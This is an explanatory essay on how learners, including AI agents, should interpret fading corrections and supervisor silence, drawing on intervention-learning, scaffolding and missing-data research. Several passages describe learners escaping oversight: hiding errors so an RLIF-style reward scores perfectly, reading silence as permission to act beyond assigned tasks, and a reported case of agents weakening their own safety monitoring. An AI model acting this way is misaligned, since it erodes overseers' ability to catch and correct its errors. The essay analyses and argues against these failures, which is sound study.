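# How AI systems should read fewer and more general corrections as their competence grows

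## Why supervisors correct less as a learner improves, and what the learner may conclude

In learning from corrections, a learner does a task while a supervisor watches and objects when something goes wrong. The learner may be a child, an apprentice, a robot or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser). A correction is any signal that an action was wrong or should change, from a hand on the steering wheel to a sentence of advice. In most such arrangements, the supervisor comments on nearly everything in the first days and on much less later, and the later comments tend to be broader.

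People who learn from others mostly take it for granted that they will be corrected less as they improve. A machine needs a rule for interpreting this change, and the hard part is how to interpret silence, when the supervisor could have commented on an action but didn't. Silence may mean that the action was right, but it may also mean that the supervisor didn't look, saw a problem but didn't mention it, or no longer cares about that part of the job.

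### Forty errors, then five

Suppose an assistant files expense items for a company. It reads each receipt, picks a category, and enters the date and the amount. In week 1 it makes 40 errors per 100 items and its supervisor corrects 36 of them. In week 10 it makes 5 errors per 100 and the supervisor corrects 2. Corrections have fallen by a factor of 18, and some of that fall is the assistant's own doing. How much? A simple identity helps:

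corrections = errors × chance of noticing × chance of acting once noticed

The last two factors, multiplied together, give the detection rate, which is the share of the learner's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects.

| Per 100 items | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 5 |
| Corrections | 36 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| Errors without a correction | 4 | 3 |
| Items without a comment | 64 | 98 |

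If the supervisor had kept detecting 90% of errors, the assistant's 5 errors would have brought 4.5 corrections. The assistant's growing competence therefore explains the fall from 36 corrections to 4.5, and a change in the supervisor explains the further fall from 4.5 to 2. The second drop is only 2.5 corrections, compared with 31.5 for the first, but it is substantial as a ratio. Errors fell by a factor of 8 and the detection rate by a factor of 2.25, so the supervisor, who used to let through one error in ten, now lets through six in ten.

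The assistant sees only the number of corrections, which is 36 in one week and 2 in another. Those 2 corrections could equally mean that it made 5 errors and the supervisor caught 40% of them, that it made 20 and the supervisor caught 10%, or that it made slightly more than 2 and the supervisor still caught 90%, as before.

Even if an assistant knows that 40% of its errors are corrected, it can't tell whether its supervisor missed the rest or let them pass. Suppose it makes five errors and receives two corrections. One supervisor might have noticed only those two because she now spot-checks, and she would object to the other three if she saw them. Another might have noticed four and decided to let two pass, at least for now, either because a taxi ride in the wrong category isn't worth a message or because she wants to see whether the assistant will catch the mistake itself.

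### Help that should disappear

Teachers withdraw help on purpose, and education research has the most developed vocabulary for this. Scaffolding is help fitted to what a learner cannot yet do alone, and it ends once the learner can. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the term to a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross. The article describes a tutor helping a child with a wooden pyramid puzzle, which let the child reach goals "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea remarks that people would find it strange if a parent kept giving such help after the child could manage alone.

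*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of studies, identifies contingency, fading and the transfer of responsibility as the defining features of scaffolding. Contingent support is help that increases after a failure and decreases after a success. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, stress that contingency depends on whether teachers increase or decrease help in response to the learner, not on how much help they give. Fading is the gradual withdrawal of help as the learner improves. Through fading, the teacher hands over responsibility for the task, which is the purpose of scaffolding.

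*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (1999) describes QUADRATIC, a computer program that Wood and Wood built to tutor 14- and 15-year-olds in algebra. It has five levels of hint, from general feedback on whether a step was acceptable to a demonstration of the next step. If a pupil makes a correct move after a level 3 hint, the next hint will be at level 2. If the pupil asks for more help instead, the program goes to level 4.

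At QUADRATIC's lowest level, a pupil who needs no help still gets an acknowledgment after every successful step, whereas the expense supervisor withdraws help and acknowledgment together. Human tutors often do the same. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), a keynote address from 2002, describes tutors moving "from doing, to guiding, to fading" and ending up "mute and inactive". On this account, good tutoring is supposed to end in silence, so a learner who hears nothing may no longer need help.

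That inference depends on the fading being contingent, and not all fading is. Martin, Dornfeld Tissenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Fading distributed scaffolds*, worked with a printed science journal that gave strong support in the early experiments of a unit, less in the middle and little at the end. Every pupil got the same reductions at the same points, whatever they had understood. A pupil could infer nothing about her own progress from the thinner prompts. An expense supervisor who checks less in week 10 because week 10 is when she always starts checking less is in the same position as the printed journal. (Whether human teachers in fact withdraw help as competence grows is a matter for experiments.)

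*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) cites several earlier studies in which people training machines also gave less feedback as learning went on. It notes that the trainers may have been responding to the learner's progress or may just have been tired. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, the success rate of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled on internal users' most challenging tasks, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 on average. These figures fit the explanation that people correct less because correcting takes effort, but without knowing how many errors users let pass, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the agent making fewer errors.

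### From specific to general

As a learner improves, the supervisor makes fewer corrections, and they usually become more general. In week 1 she writes that the dinner on 3 March belongs under client entertainment, not travel. In week 10 she writes that the assistant should check who attended a meal before choosing a category.

Corrections often become less frequent and more general at the same time. In QUADRATIC, a run of successes moves the pupil toward general feedback and away from demonstrations. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier set of classroom prompts that began with explicit help on the task and moved to questions about when and why to use a method. But either change can happen without the other. An auditor may send one exact fix a month, and a nervous manager may send vague reminders every morning.

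A supervisor can send far fewer corrections and still steer as much of the work as before, because one correction can apply to many cases. For example, a single remark about recording who was at the table covers every restaurant receipt the assistant will ever file. A drop in the number of corrections therefore doesn't necessarily mean less supervision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports something similar in how people direct coding agents. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work the agent did per instruction.

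### The basic terms of learning from feedback

A policy is the rule a learner uses to choose an action in each situation. The expense assistant's policy in week 1 might include "enter restaurant receipts under travel". A reward is a number that scores what the learner did, and a reward-based learner tries to maximize its total reward over time. Feedback is any response from the supervisor, including praise, scolding, a number or a correction.

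MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback works better as a comment on behavior, roughly "that was good" or "that was bad", than as a reward to maximize. In earlier experiments, learners that treated feedback as a reward fell into cycles that earned praise without doing what the trainer wanted. MacGlashan and colleagues add that feedback is often policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on the learner's current policy. The same action can earn praise from a trainer who has watched poor work and a scolding from one who has watched good work.

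According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a trainer need not be an expert at performing a task, but must be able to judge the behavior accurately. The need for accurate judgment is one reason to expect supervisors to become less likely to notice each error as a learner improves. The 40 errors of week 1 include many that anyone would spot, but the 5 that remain in week 10 are likely to be the ones that look right.

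An intervention is a correction in which the supervisor stops the system or takes over while it acts. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, observe that an intervention marks a behavior as unacceptable without showing what should replace it. In their example, a supervisor hits the emergency stop when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every stop either by landing well or by never going near the ground.

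A likelihood ratio measures evidence by how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose a supervisor never comments on correct entries. In week 1, the supervisor also says nothing about 10% of the wrong ones, so silence is 10 times as probable if an entry is right as if it is wrong. In week 10, the supervisor says nothing about 60% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, and silence is much weaker evidence that an entry is right.

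The uncommented entries are more reliable than they used to be. In week 1, 4 of the 64 were wrong, about 6%; in week 10, 3 of the 98 were, about 3%. The assistant now rarely makes mistakes, whether or not anyone checks its work. It could therefore generally trust its uncommented entries, even though a missing comment is almost no evidence that an entry is right.

### What goes wrong

A learner may mistake silence for approval. For example, the assistant might file a conference fee under training, hear nothing, and count the entry as a success to repeat. If the entry was one of the three uncorrected errors, the assistant will misfile the next conference fee too.

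In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do simulated shopping tasks by day and retrained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One version of the judge relied on users' reactions and mistook polite give-ups, such as "thanks for trying", for success. Three of the five models trained this way collapsed after the first night of training. A polite farewell is not quite silence, but reading either one as success makes the same mistake of treating a lack of complaint as approval.

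The other misreading is to take the supervisor's silence as a change of goal. In week 1 the supervisor kept correcting the date format. By week 3 the assistant had it right, so the comments stopped. If the assistant infers what matters from what the supervisor talks about, it will conclude that dates no longer matter and may stop following the format.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced a version of this on a small wheeled robot, using TAMER, an older method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of how much an action is worth. They trained the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it stayed, as they wanted. They gave it a single reward for that, and it drove forward. One reward was less than the burst it had received before, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying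 until it fell below the estimate for moving forward. TAMER doesn't model a changing goal, but here too weaker praise for a correct action led the robot to abandon it.

If a learner protects itself by attributing every silence to its own progress, it would make the opposite mistake and ignore a real change in its goal. Suppose the company raises the amount below which it needs no receipt. The supervisor stops asking about coffee receipts, but the assistant keeps chasing colleagues for them because it believes the silence only means it has become good at the job. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code's autonomy, changes of requirements accounted for 5% of the times people interrupted the agent, while missing technical context or corrections accounted for 32%. The 5% covers only changes that someone mentioned, so it excludes unannounced ones like the new receipt threshold.

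*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules and removes an existing requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. This prevents the date-format failure, because silence never removes a rule. But a requirement the user has quietly given up stays in force until somebody says so. I don't see a setting that avoids both problems using silence alone, because whatever makes a learner quicker to drop an abandoned requirement also makes it quicker to drop one the user still wants.

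Five views compete over what the assistant should make of the 98 entries in week 10 that drew no comment.

- An uncorrected action is an approved one, so the assistant should count all 98 entries as right and carry on in the same way.
- Silence teaches nothing reliable, so the assistant should learn from the two corrections and leave the other entries out of its lessons.
- Feedback is relative to what the learner already does, so a missing comment means only that an entry was about as good as the assistant's usual work.
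- Silence means whatever the supervisor's habits make it mean, so the assistant should estimate how often this particular person comments on right and on wrong entries before it concludes anything.
- Supervisor and learner should settle the meaning of silence between them, for instance by agreeing that an entry without a comment by Friday is one the supervisor has checked and accepted.

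## The view that an uncorrected action is an approved one

The case for reading silence as approval is strongest when a supervisor watches every move and can stop the learner at once. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal sees each turn the pupil makes and brakes if one looks dangerous, so when she doesn't brake, she has judged the turn acceptable. In an hour's lesson she might brake three times and allow several hundred other maneuvers, so a pupil who learned only from the braking would ignore most of her judgments.

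The instructor also gives these judgments without extra effort. DAgger, an older method of training robots, instead asks an expert to name the right action in every situation the robot gets into. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, explain why experts do this badly: they don't control the robot while they label, so they don't experience the effects of their labels, and they respond late and then over-correct. To approve an action by silence, the instructor only has to keep watching. But Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, point out that she has to follow the whole training run, predict where the robot is heading and step in immediately, which they call a significant cognitive burden. So silence takes no extra effort only if the instructor is already paying attention, and an instructor who has stopped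 paying attention is silent too.

### Silence as a label

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues first turned this idea into an algorithm in their 2020 paper *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that the supervisor considers some set of actions good enough in each situation. She leaves the robot alone while it stays within that set, even if she would have acted differently herself. As soon as it leaves the set, she takes over, steers it back and returns control.

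The learner keeps a score Q(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in situation s, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. The supervisor's behavior puts three kinds of constraint on these scores, where B is a fixed threshold between acceptable and bad:

- If an action passed without a takeover, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- If an action came shortly before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- If the supervisor chose action a after taking over, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

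Training penalizes each violation in proportion to its size. If an action passed but its score is 0.3 above B, the penalty is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the score drops to B. Silence therefore never pushes a score below B. The penalty treats a clumsy turn and a perfect one the same way if both passed, which fits what the supervisor has revealed.

The second constraint matters because by the time the supervisor takes the controls, the robot has been heading for trouble, uncorrected, for a while. In their experiments, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 meters of driving, as bad. So even the strongest supporters of the view don't treat every uncorrected action as approved.

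They tested the method on a car one-tenth of normal size that had to get around a sharp corner. It needed 1,120 steps of driving before it consistently avoided collisions, and a human expert was at the controls for 311 of them. Most of the other 809 steps got their labels from the expert's silence. For comparison, they trained the car with HG-DAgger, which copies what the expert does during takeovers and discards the rest. That took only 560 steps, 223 of them by the expert, so on the real car learning from silence was slower. (In simulation it was faster.)

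The benefit was smoother driving. On a measure of jerky steering, the car trained with silence ended at 0.0135 and the HG-DAgger car at 0.0217, compared with 0.0114 for the human expert. Spencer and colleagues argue that takeovers are mostly emergency swerves, so a car that learns only from takeovers learns to swerve. They also construct a small example in which a learner copies every rescue perfectly but still needs rescuing every time, because the rescues don't teach it to avoid trouble.

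The expert in that experiment was told to intervene as consistently as possible. When Spencer and colleagues varied a simulated supervisor's tolerance, the car learned very little from a supervisor that almost never intervened. In a racing game, they used a simulated supervisor that often scored similar-looking situations very differently, and the learner's performance plateaued.

That last result matters for supervisors who correct less over time. Suppose the expense assistant files a conference fee under training in week 1 and the supervisor corrects it. In week 10 it does the same and she lets it pass. Spencer and colleagues' method pools data from all rounds, so the score for that action would have to satisfy both Q > B and Q ≤ B, which is impossible. The method cannot represent a supervisor whose attention or standards have changed.

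### Silence as a reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses silence more simply. Its method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. The learner maximizes its total reward by avoiding interventions, and doesn't have to copy what the supervisor does after taking over.

Learning to avoid interventions helps when the supervisor can recognize a mistake but can't fix it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates her learns to slam on the brakes, while one that learns to avoid interventions stays out of situations where she would need to.

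The method needs the timing of interventions to track how bad the learner's actions are. In most of the simulated tests, the supervisor compares the value of the learner's action with the value of the one she would have taken. If hers is better by more than a margin δ, she intervenes with a high probability, such as 95%, and otherwise with a probability of 5%. She can be much better at judging actions than at performing the task herself. On a simulated two-legged walker, Luo and colleagues used a supervisor who could reach only about 20% of a reference expert's score. The RLIF learner still reached 103% of the expert's score, while HG-DAgger reached 12%. When the supervisor intervened at random moments instead, the RLIF learner reached only 19%, so it had been learning mostly from the timing. On a hopping robot with a similarly weak supervisor, the difference was smaller, 108% against 75%.

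RLIF also worked with a human supervisor and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after six rounds of practice, about 20 minutes in all, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

A more tolerant supervisor gives the learner a weaker guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained learner can fall short of the best policy, and the limit includes the term δε / (1 − γ). δ is the supervisor's tolerance, ε measures how often the learner's action differs from the supervisor's, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that sets how far ahead the learner looks. With γ = 0.99, the term is 100 times δε. A fault too small to prompt an intervention can add up if the learner repeats it at every step.

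In simulation, Luo and colleagues found that interventions became rarer as the learner improved, and took this as a sign that the interventions carried useful information. But their simulated supervisor had a fixed margin and never got tired, so only the learner could cause the decline. How people supervise an improving robot is a separate, empirical question. If the expense assistant scored itself this way, it would get −36 in week 1 and −2 in week 10. If the supervisor had stayed as attentive as in week 1, the week 10 score would have been −4.5. The assistant would count the 2.5-point difference as its own improvement, even though it came from the supervisor paying less attention.

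### What avoiding interventions leaves open

A learner that avoids every intervention may still do the job badly. Pronovost and colleagues work out when this happens, using geometry.

They describe a policy by how often it leads the learner to take each action in each situation. This is its visitation distribution:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the learner is in situation s and takes action a at step t)

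The factor γᵗ gives later steps less weight, and (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the expense assistant can do three things with a receipt: file it correctly, file it in the wrong category, or leave it in a "pending" folder. Each receipt is a separate decision, so the assistant's visitation distribution is three shares, such as 70% correct, 20% wrong and 10% pending. The possible combinations form a triangle, with a corner for each action. In larger problems the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, but the reasoning is the same.

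Next comes the supervisor. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that she intervenes when the learner takes action a in situation s. The policy's overall intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

This is a weighted sum of the shares, so it changes at a constant rate in any direction across the triangle. It is therefore lowest at a corner, along an edge or over the whole triangle. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of lowest points the minimal-intervention face. Every policy on it draws as few interventions as possible, so the interventions give the learner no reason to prefer one to another.

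If the supervisor corrects every wrong category and never mentions the pending folder, the assistant's intervention rate is the share of wrong entries. The minimal-intervention face is the edge where that share is zero, which runs from filing everything correctly to filing nothing. If she also complains about pending receipts, the face shrinks to the single corner where the assistant files every receipt correctly.

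Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face:

gap = max over d and d′ on the face of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r*(s, a)

Here r* is the reward the supervisor cares about, which the learner never sees. If a correct entry is worth 1 and a pending one is worth 0, the gap is 1 when she ignores the folder and 0 when she objects to it. When the gap is small, any policy that avoids interventions is nearly as good as the best one on the face, but when it is large, the best and worst policies may be equally free of corrections. A supervisor who objects to just one action in one situation leaves a huge face, since every policy that avoids that action is on it.

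In their lunar lander simulation, for example, the supervisor stops the lander only for descending too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, the lander learned to stay away from the ground and never completed the task. The results also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect when the objective doesn't determine which of many policies to choose. In another simulation, a running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

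How a supervisor misses errors can matter more than how many she misses. Suppose she catches 40% of wrong categories at random. The intervention rate is then 0.4 times the share of wrong entries, which is still lowest when no entries are wrong. The assistant needs more entries to learn from, but it learns the same thing. Now suppose she catches every wrong category but never notices a wrong client code. She may still catch 40% of errors overall, but the assistant can get every client code wrong without being corrected. A 40% detection rate is therefore not enough to tell whether she misses errors at random or misses one kind entirely.

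### Staying close to a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to give the learner a second source of information. They call it Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts from a prior policy π₀, which the learner might have acquired by imitating demonstrations, and it trains a new policy π to maximize

the expected total of γᵗ × (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × KL(π, π₀))

The first term penalizes interventions. The second, weighted by ω, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the prior's. Pronovost and colleagues keep ω small, at 0.001 for the lander. As ω approaches zero, the learner's policy approaches the one on the minimal-intervention face that is closest to the prior.

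Suppose the assistant's prior policy files 70% of receipts correctly, files 20% wrongly and leaves 10% pending, and the supervisor objects only to wrong entries. RIFT removes the wrong entries and keeps the other two outcomes in their old proportion of 7 to 1, so the assistant ends up filing 87.5% correctly and leaving 12.5% pending. RLIF, as Pronovost and colleagues analyze it, singles out only the most random of the policies that draw no objections, which here files half the receipts correctly and leaves half pending. The assistant would then receive no objections but file fewer receipts correctly than it did before training.

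In the lander experiments, Pronovost and colleagues simulated the expert with a policy trained on the true reward. They then made the interventions late, unreliable or too frequent. The table gives the share of flights that landed successfully.

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander on time | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
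| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 90% of flights for no reason | 67% | 91% |
| Stops about 99% of flights for no reason | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures are uncertain by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points in most rows, so small differences between them mean little. RIFT's advantage exceeds this uncertainty in the first five rows. It narrows to 24 points when the supervisor stops about 90% of flights for no reason, and it nearly vanishes at 99%, where both methods have almost no complete flights to learn from.

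The rows on missed stops look encouraging for a learner whose supervisor's attention is fading, but they make the expense supervisor's case look better than it is. A lander can stay in trouble for many steps, which gives its supervisor repeated chances to stop it. If it descends too fast for 10 steps and she misses 80% of them at random, she still has an 89% chance of stopping it. The expense supervisor sees a misfiled receipt only once. The misses in these experiments were also random, so the results don't address the example of the face. No people took part as supervisors.

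### When the prior is at fault

RIFT fills gaps in supervision with the prior policy's behavior, so it works only as well as that policy. Suppose the assistant began with a policy that files 30% of receipts correctly, files 20% wrongly and leaves 50% pending. RIFT again removes the wrong entries and keeps the rest in proportion. The assistant now files 37.5% correctly and leaves 62.5% pending, which is worse than the even split under RLIF.

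Pronovost and colleagues deliberately built a faulty prior by training a lander policy from scratch on the intervention signal alone, so it contained no information beyond what the interventions provided. It succeeded in nearly half its flights, and RIFT barely changed that rate. In other tests, the rule for stopping the lander concerned only the horizontal direction. Some RIFT landers then crashed into the ground, which the rule did nothing to prevent.

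They also prove that no way of choosing is safe in general. If the face contains at least two distinct visitation distributions, then for any method of picking one, there is some true reward under which another would have been better. Their guarantee for RIFT is also modest. A learner anchored to its prior won't draw more interventions than the prior did, but it isn't guaranteed to do the job better, and on a large face it can draw fewer interventions without improving at the job.

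This problem becomes more serious as the learner improves, because the errors that survive are the ones that neither the prior nor the supervisor has removed. If the assistant has always filed conference fees under training and the supervisor never notices, under RIFT it has no reason to change. A prior could catch the error only if it came from another source, such as a colleague's correctly filed reports. A prior built from the assistant's own uncorrected work would make the problem worse, because each error the supervisor missed would be treated as approved and also added to the prior as a habit worth keeping. The assistant could also model why this particular supervisor intervenes, and use that to work out which errors she tends to miss.

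### Evidence and permission

People who treat an uncorrected action as an approved one often conflate two claims. The first is that a particular entry was probably acceptable because the supervisor could have stopped it and didn't object. The second is that, because she hasn't objected so far, the assistant may file without waiting for her review, handle larger sums or start paying claims itself.

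The methods above support only the first claim. Spencer and colleagues label actions the robot took while someone was watching. Their car generalizes because it scores each maneuver by features such as the car's distance from the nearest obstacle, so an uncorrected turn at one corner makes a similar turn at the next look acceptable. But the car is still predicting what the supervisor would allow, and she can correct it at the next corner if it is wrong.

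Predicting more accurately doesn't give an assistant permission to act. Suppose the assistant has filed 1,000 receipts in a row correctly and knows it. The company may still require a person to approve each payment because it wants two parties involved in moving money, regardless of the assistant's accuracy. The assistant can't treat a lack of complaints about its filing as permission to pay claims, which has to come from someone with the authority to change the rule.

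It is reasonable to object to a firm line between silence and permission, because in practice they often arrive together. Apprentices take on more as their masters leave them alone, and the purpose of fading in scaffolding is to hand over responsibility. But the teacher hands over only the task the pupil has been practicing in front of her. A pupil who can solve equations unaided may reasonably go on solving them without asking, though she can't conclude that she may now mark her own exam.

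Assigning a learner a task doesn't permit everything it might do along the way. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A learner that takes silence as permission to work with less oversight also loses the evidence it was relying on. The expense supervisor's silence had a likelihood ratio of 10 in week 1 and about 1.7 in week 10. If the assistant stops showing her the ledger because she has been silent, the detection rate drops to zero and the ratio to 1, so her silence no longer carries any information about its work. Under RLIF's reward, though, a week in which she sees nothing still scores 0, the highest possible score.

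## The view that silence should be ignored

A learner can also ignore silence. If the expense assistant learns only from the entries its supervisor comments on, a week in which she sees nothing gives it no evidence, and it gains nothing by hiding the ledger. In week 10 it learns that two entries were wrong and draws no conclusion about the other 98.

This view is attractive because a comment needs much less interpretation than silence does. "This dinner belongs under client entertainment" means about the same from an attentive supervisor as from a tired one. But the supervisor's silence had become much weaker evidence by week 10, and the assistant couldn't see the change. A learner that draws nothing from silence cannot misread it. Kongsilp's shopping models, which collapsed after a judge mistook polite give-ups for success, show how much damage a misreading can do. On Spencer and colleagues'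 real car, learning from takeovers alone was also faster than learning from both takeovers and silence, though the driving was less smooth.

### Learners that count only comments

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat a person's "right" or "wrong" as a label on an action, not as a reward to add up. Their algorithm, Advise, counts the labels that each action has received in each situation. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

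Pr(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the chance that any one label is correct. With C = 0.7, one "wrong" label lowers the probability to 0.30, a second to 0.16 and a third to 0.07. With no labels, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5, whatever C is. An action that has passed 200 times without comment therefore gets the same 0.5 as one the learner has never tried. In their simulations, Griffith and colleagues vary how often the teacher comments, but that frequency appears nowhere in the formula.

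Advise multiplies the action probabilities it gets from labels by those of a second policy, which it learns from the game's score. If a situation has no labels, or every action in it has the same label count, the second policy determines the choice. Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is a learner without a teacher and 1 is the best possible score, Advise reached 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher labeled every action and 0.21 when the teacher labeled one in ten. In Frogger it fell from 0.45 to 0.16. The labels were always correct, so the scores fell only because there were fewer labels.

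In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) looked at what happens when the trainer leaves. Their learner keeps one estimate, Q, of the reward it will get from the task and another, H, of the feedback a person would give. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on H shrinks with every step. H changes only when the learner receives feedback, so silence has no effect on it.

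In one experiment, the learner had to find its way through an 8 × 8 maze. A simulated observer approved of moves toward the goal and disapproved of all others, but some of this feedback dropped out at random. Every method did worse when feedback was rarer, especially Deep TAMER, which relies only on H. When the observer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept improving because it still received a reward for reaching the goal. A simulated taxi task gave the same result. The expense assistant is in Deep TAMER's position because it receives no separate reward for a correct ledger.

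### When missing data can be ignored

Arakawa and colleagues note that people don't always respond when an agent does something right. In their maze, however, the observer was equally likely to stay silent after good and bad moves, so it was safe to ignore the silence.

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a statistician may ignore the process that makes data go missing. The central condition is that the data are "missing at random", which means that, given what the statistician has observed, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The name is slightly misleading, because the gaps may have a cause as long as the statistician can observe it. Suppose the supervisor checks half of all claims above $500 and a tenth of the smaller ones, and marks each one she checks as right or wrong. The assistant can see the amounts, so it can estimate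 its success rate separately for large and small claims and ignore the claims she didn't check.

A supervisor who speaks mainly about errors breaks this condition. Whether an entry is right is the missing value, and it is also what decides whether she comments. Suppose that she praises a few right entries, and that her praise thins out along with her corrections:

| Per 100 items | Week 1 | Week 10 |
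|---|---|---|
| Right entries | 60 | 95 |
| Right entries she praises | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong entries she corrects | 36 | 2 |
| Success rate among entries with a comment | 25% | 33% |
| True success rate | 60% | 95% |

An assistant that counts only the entries with a comment would think it was still failing two times in three. If she gave no praise at all, it would put its success rate at 0% in both weeks. In general, if s is the true success rate, p the chance that she comments on a right entry and d her detection rate, the share of right entries among those with a comment is

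s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × d)

For any s between 0 and 1, this equals s only if p = d, meaning she is as likely to comment on good work as on bad. More data of the same kind doesn't help. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) makes this point about customer ratings. They come disproportionately from people with very good or very bad experiences, so the ratings alone generally can't determine what customers as a whole think.

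The bias reverses when people respond mainly to success. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn from users copying an answer. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. A model that learned only from copied answers would have no examples of failure. Wang and colleagues instead estimate both whether the user liked each answer and whether it was the sort of answer a user would copy.

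A defender of ignoring silence could say that the assistant needs only the individual lessons, not its success rate. A correction of one entry is sound evidence about that entry, however the supervisor chose it, but it can mislead the assistant when the assistant generalizes from it. Suppose the assistant files 50 restaurant receipts under client entertainment, 45 of them correctly, and the supervisor corrects two of the five errors and says nothing else. If Advise treats all restaurant receipts as one situation, it has two "wrong" labels and no "right" ones. With C = 0.7, it calculates a 16% probability that the category is right, so the assistant may stop using a category that was right for 90% of the receipts.

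For Bayesian and likelihood-based estimates, Rubin also requires that whatever governs the gaps in the data be "distinct" from the quantity under study. Contingent fading violates this requirement even when the checks are random. Suppose the supervisor checks a random half of the entries while the assistant struggles and a random tenth once it does well. The entries she checks still give a fair estimate of its success rate. But the drop from a half to a tenth reflects her judgment of its work, and an assistant that ignores silence loses that information.

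Sometimes later events can stand in for the missing comments. In medicine, patients who feel worse may be more likely to skip a questionnaire, but their lab results still reach the record. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses such later observations to recover the average reward. In a simplified expense example, auditors query 80% of wrong entries and 10% of right ones, and in week 10 they query 13.5% of all entries. The success rate s must then satisfy 0.1s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.135, which gives 95%.

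Two of Wei and colleagues' assumptions are hard to meet here. First, every kind of outcome must have some chance of drawing a comment, because their method learns how rewards relate to later events from the cases where the reward is observed. A supervisor who never confirms a correct entry violates this assumption. Second, the comment must not affect what happens next, but a correction usually does, because the assistant fixes the entry before the auditors see it.

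### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, separate the value of an action from what the learner sees of that value. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reward-based learning, a learner moves between situations by taking actions and sees a reward after each one. Parisi and colleagues add a monitor, a second process with its own states and actions. The environment still produces a reward for every action, but the monitor determines whether the learner sees it or gets the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable". The learner's goal is to maximize total reward, including rewards it never sees.

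Their example is a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. It hears no complaint, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner were home. Likewise, when the expense supervisor stops mentioning dates, only the monitor has changed, and a correct date is as valuable as before. A learner with this model would keep using the date format, but it would also keep chasing coffee receipts after the company raised its threshold, because the model contains a single, fixed reward function.

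The obvious shortcut is to record an unseen reward as zero, but zero is a definite claim about the action. As under RLIF's reward, an assistant that loses points only for the errors its supervisor sees can gain by hiding them. When rewards are positive, the same shortcut makes a learner crave attention. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for overwatering, and could pay 0.2 to see its reward for a step. The best policy is to stop paying once the robot knows how to water. The robot that recorded unseen rewards as zero never stopped, since watering seemed to earn 0.8 with the monitor on and nothing with it off. (Zero is a reasonable value in COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, where it means that an action was about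 as good as the learner's usual.)

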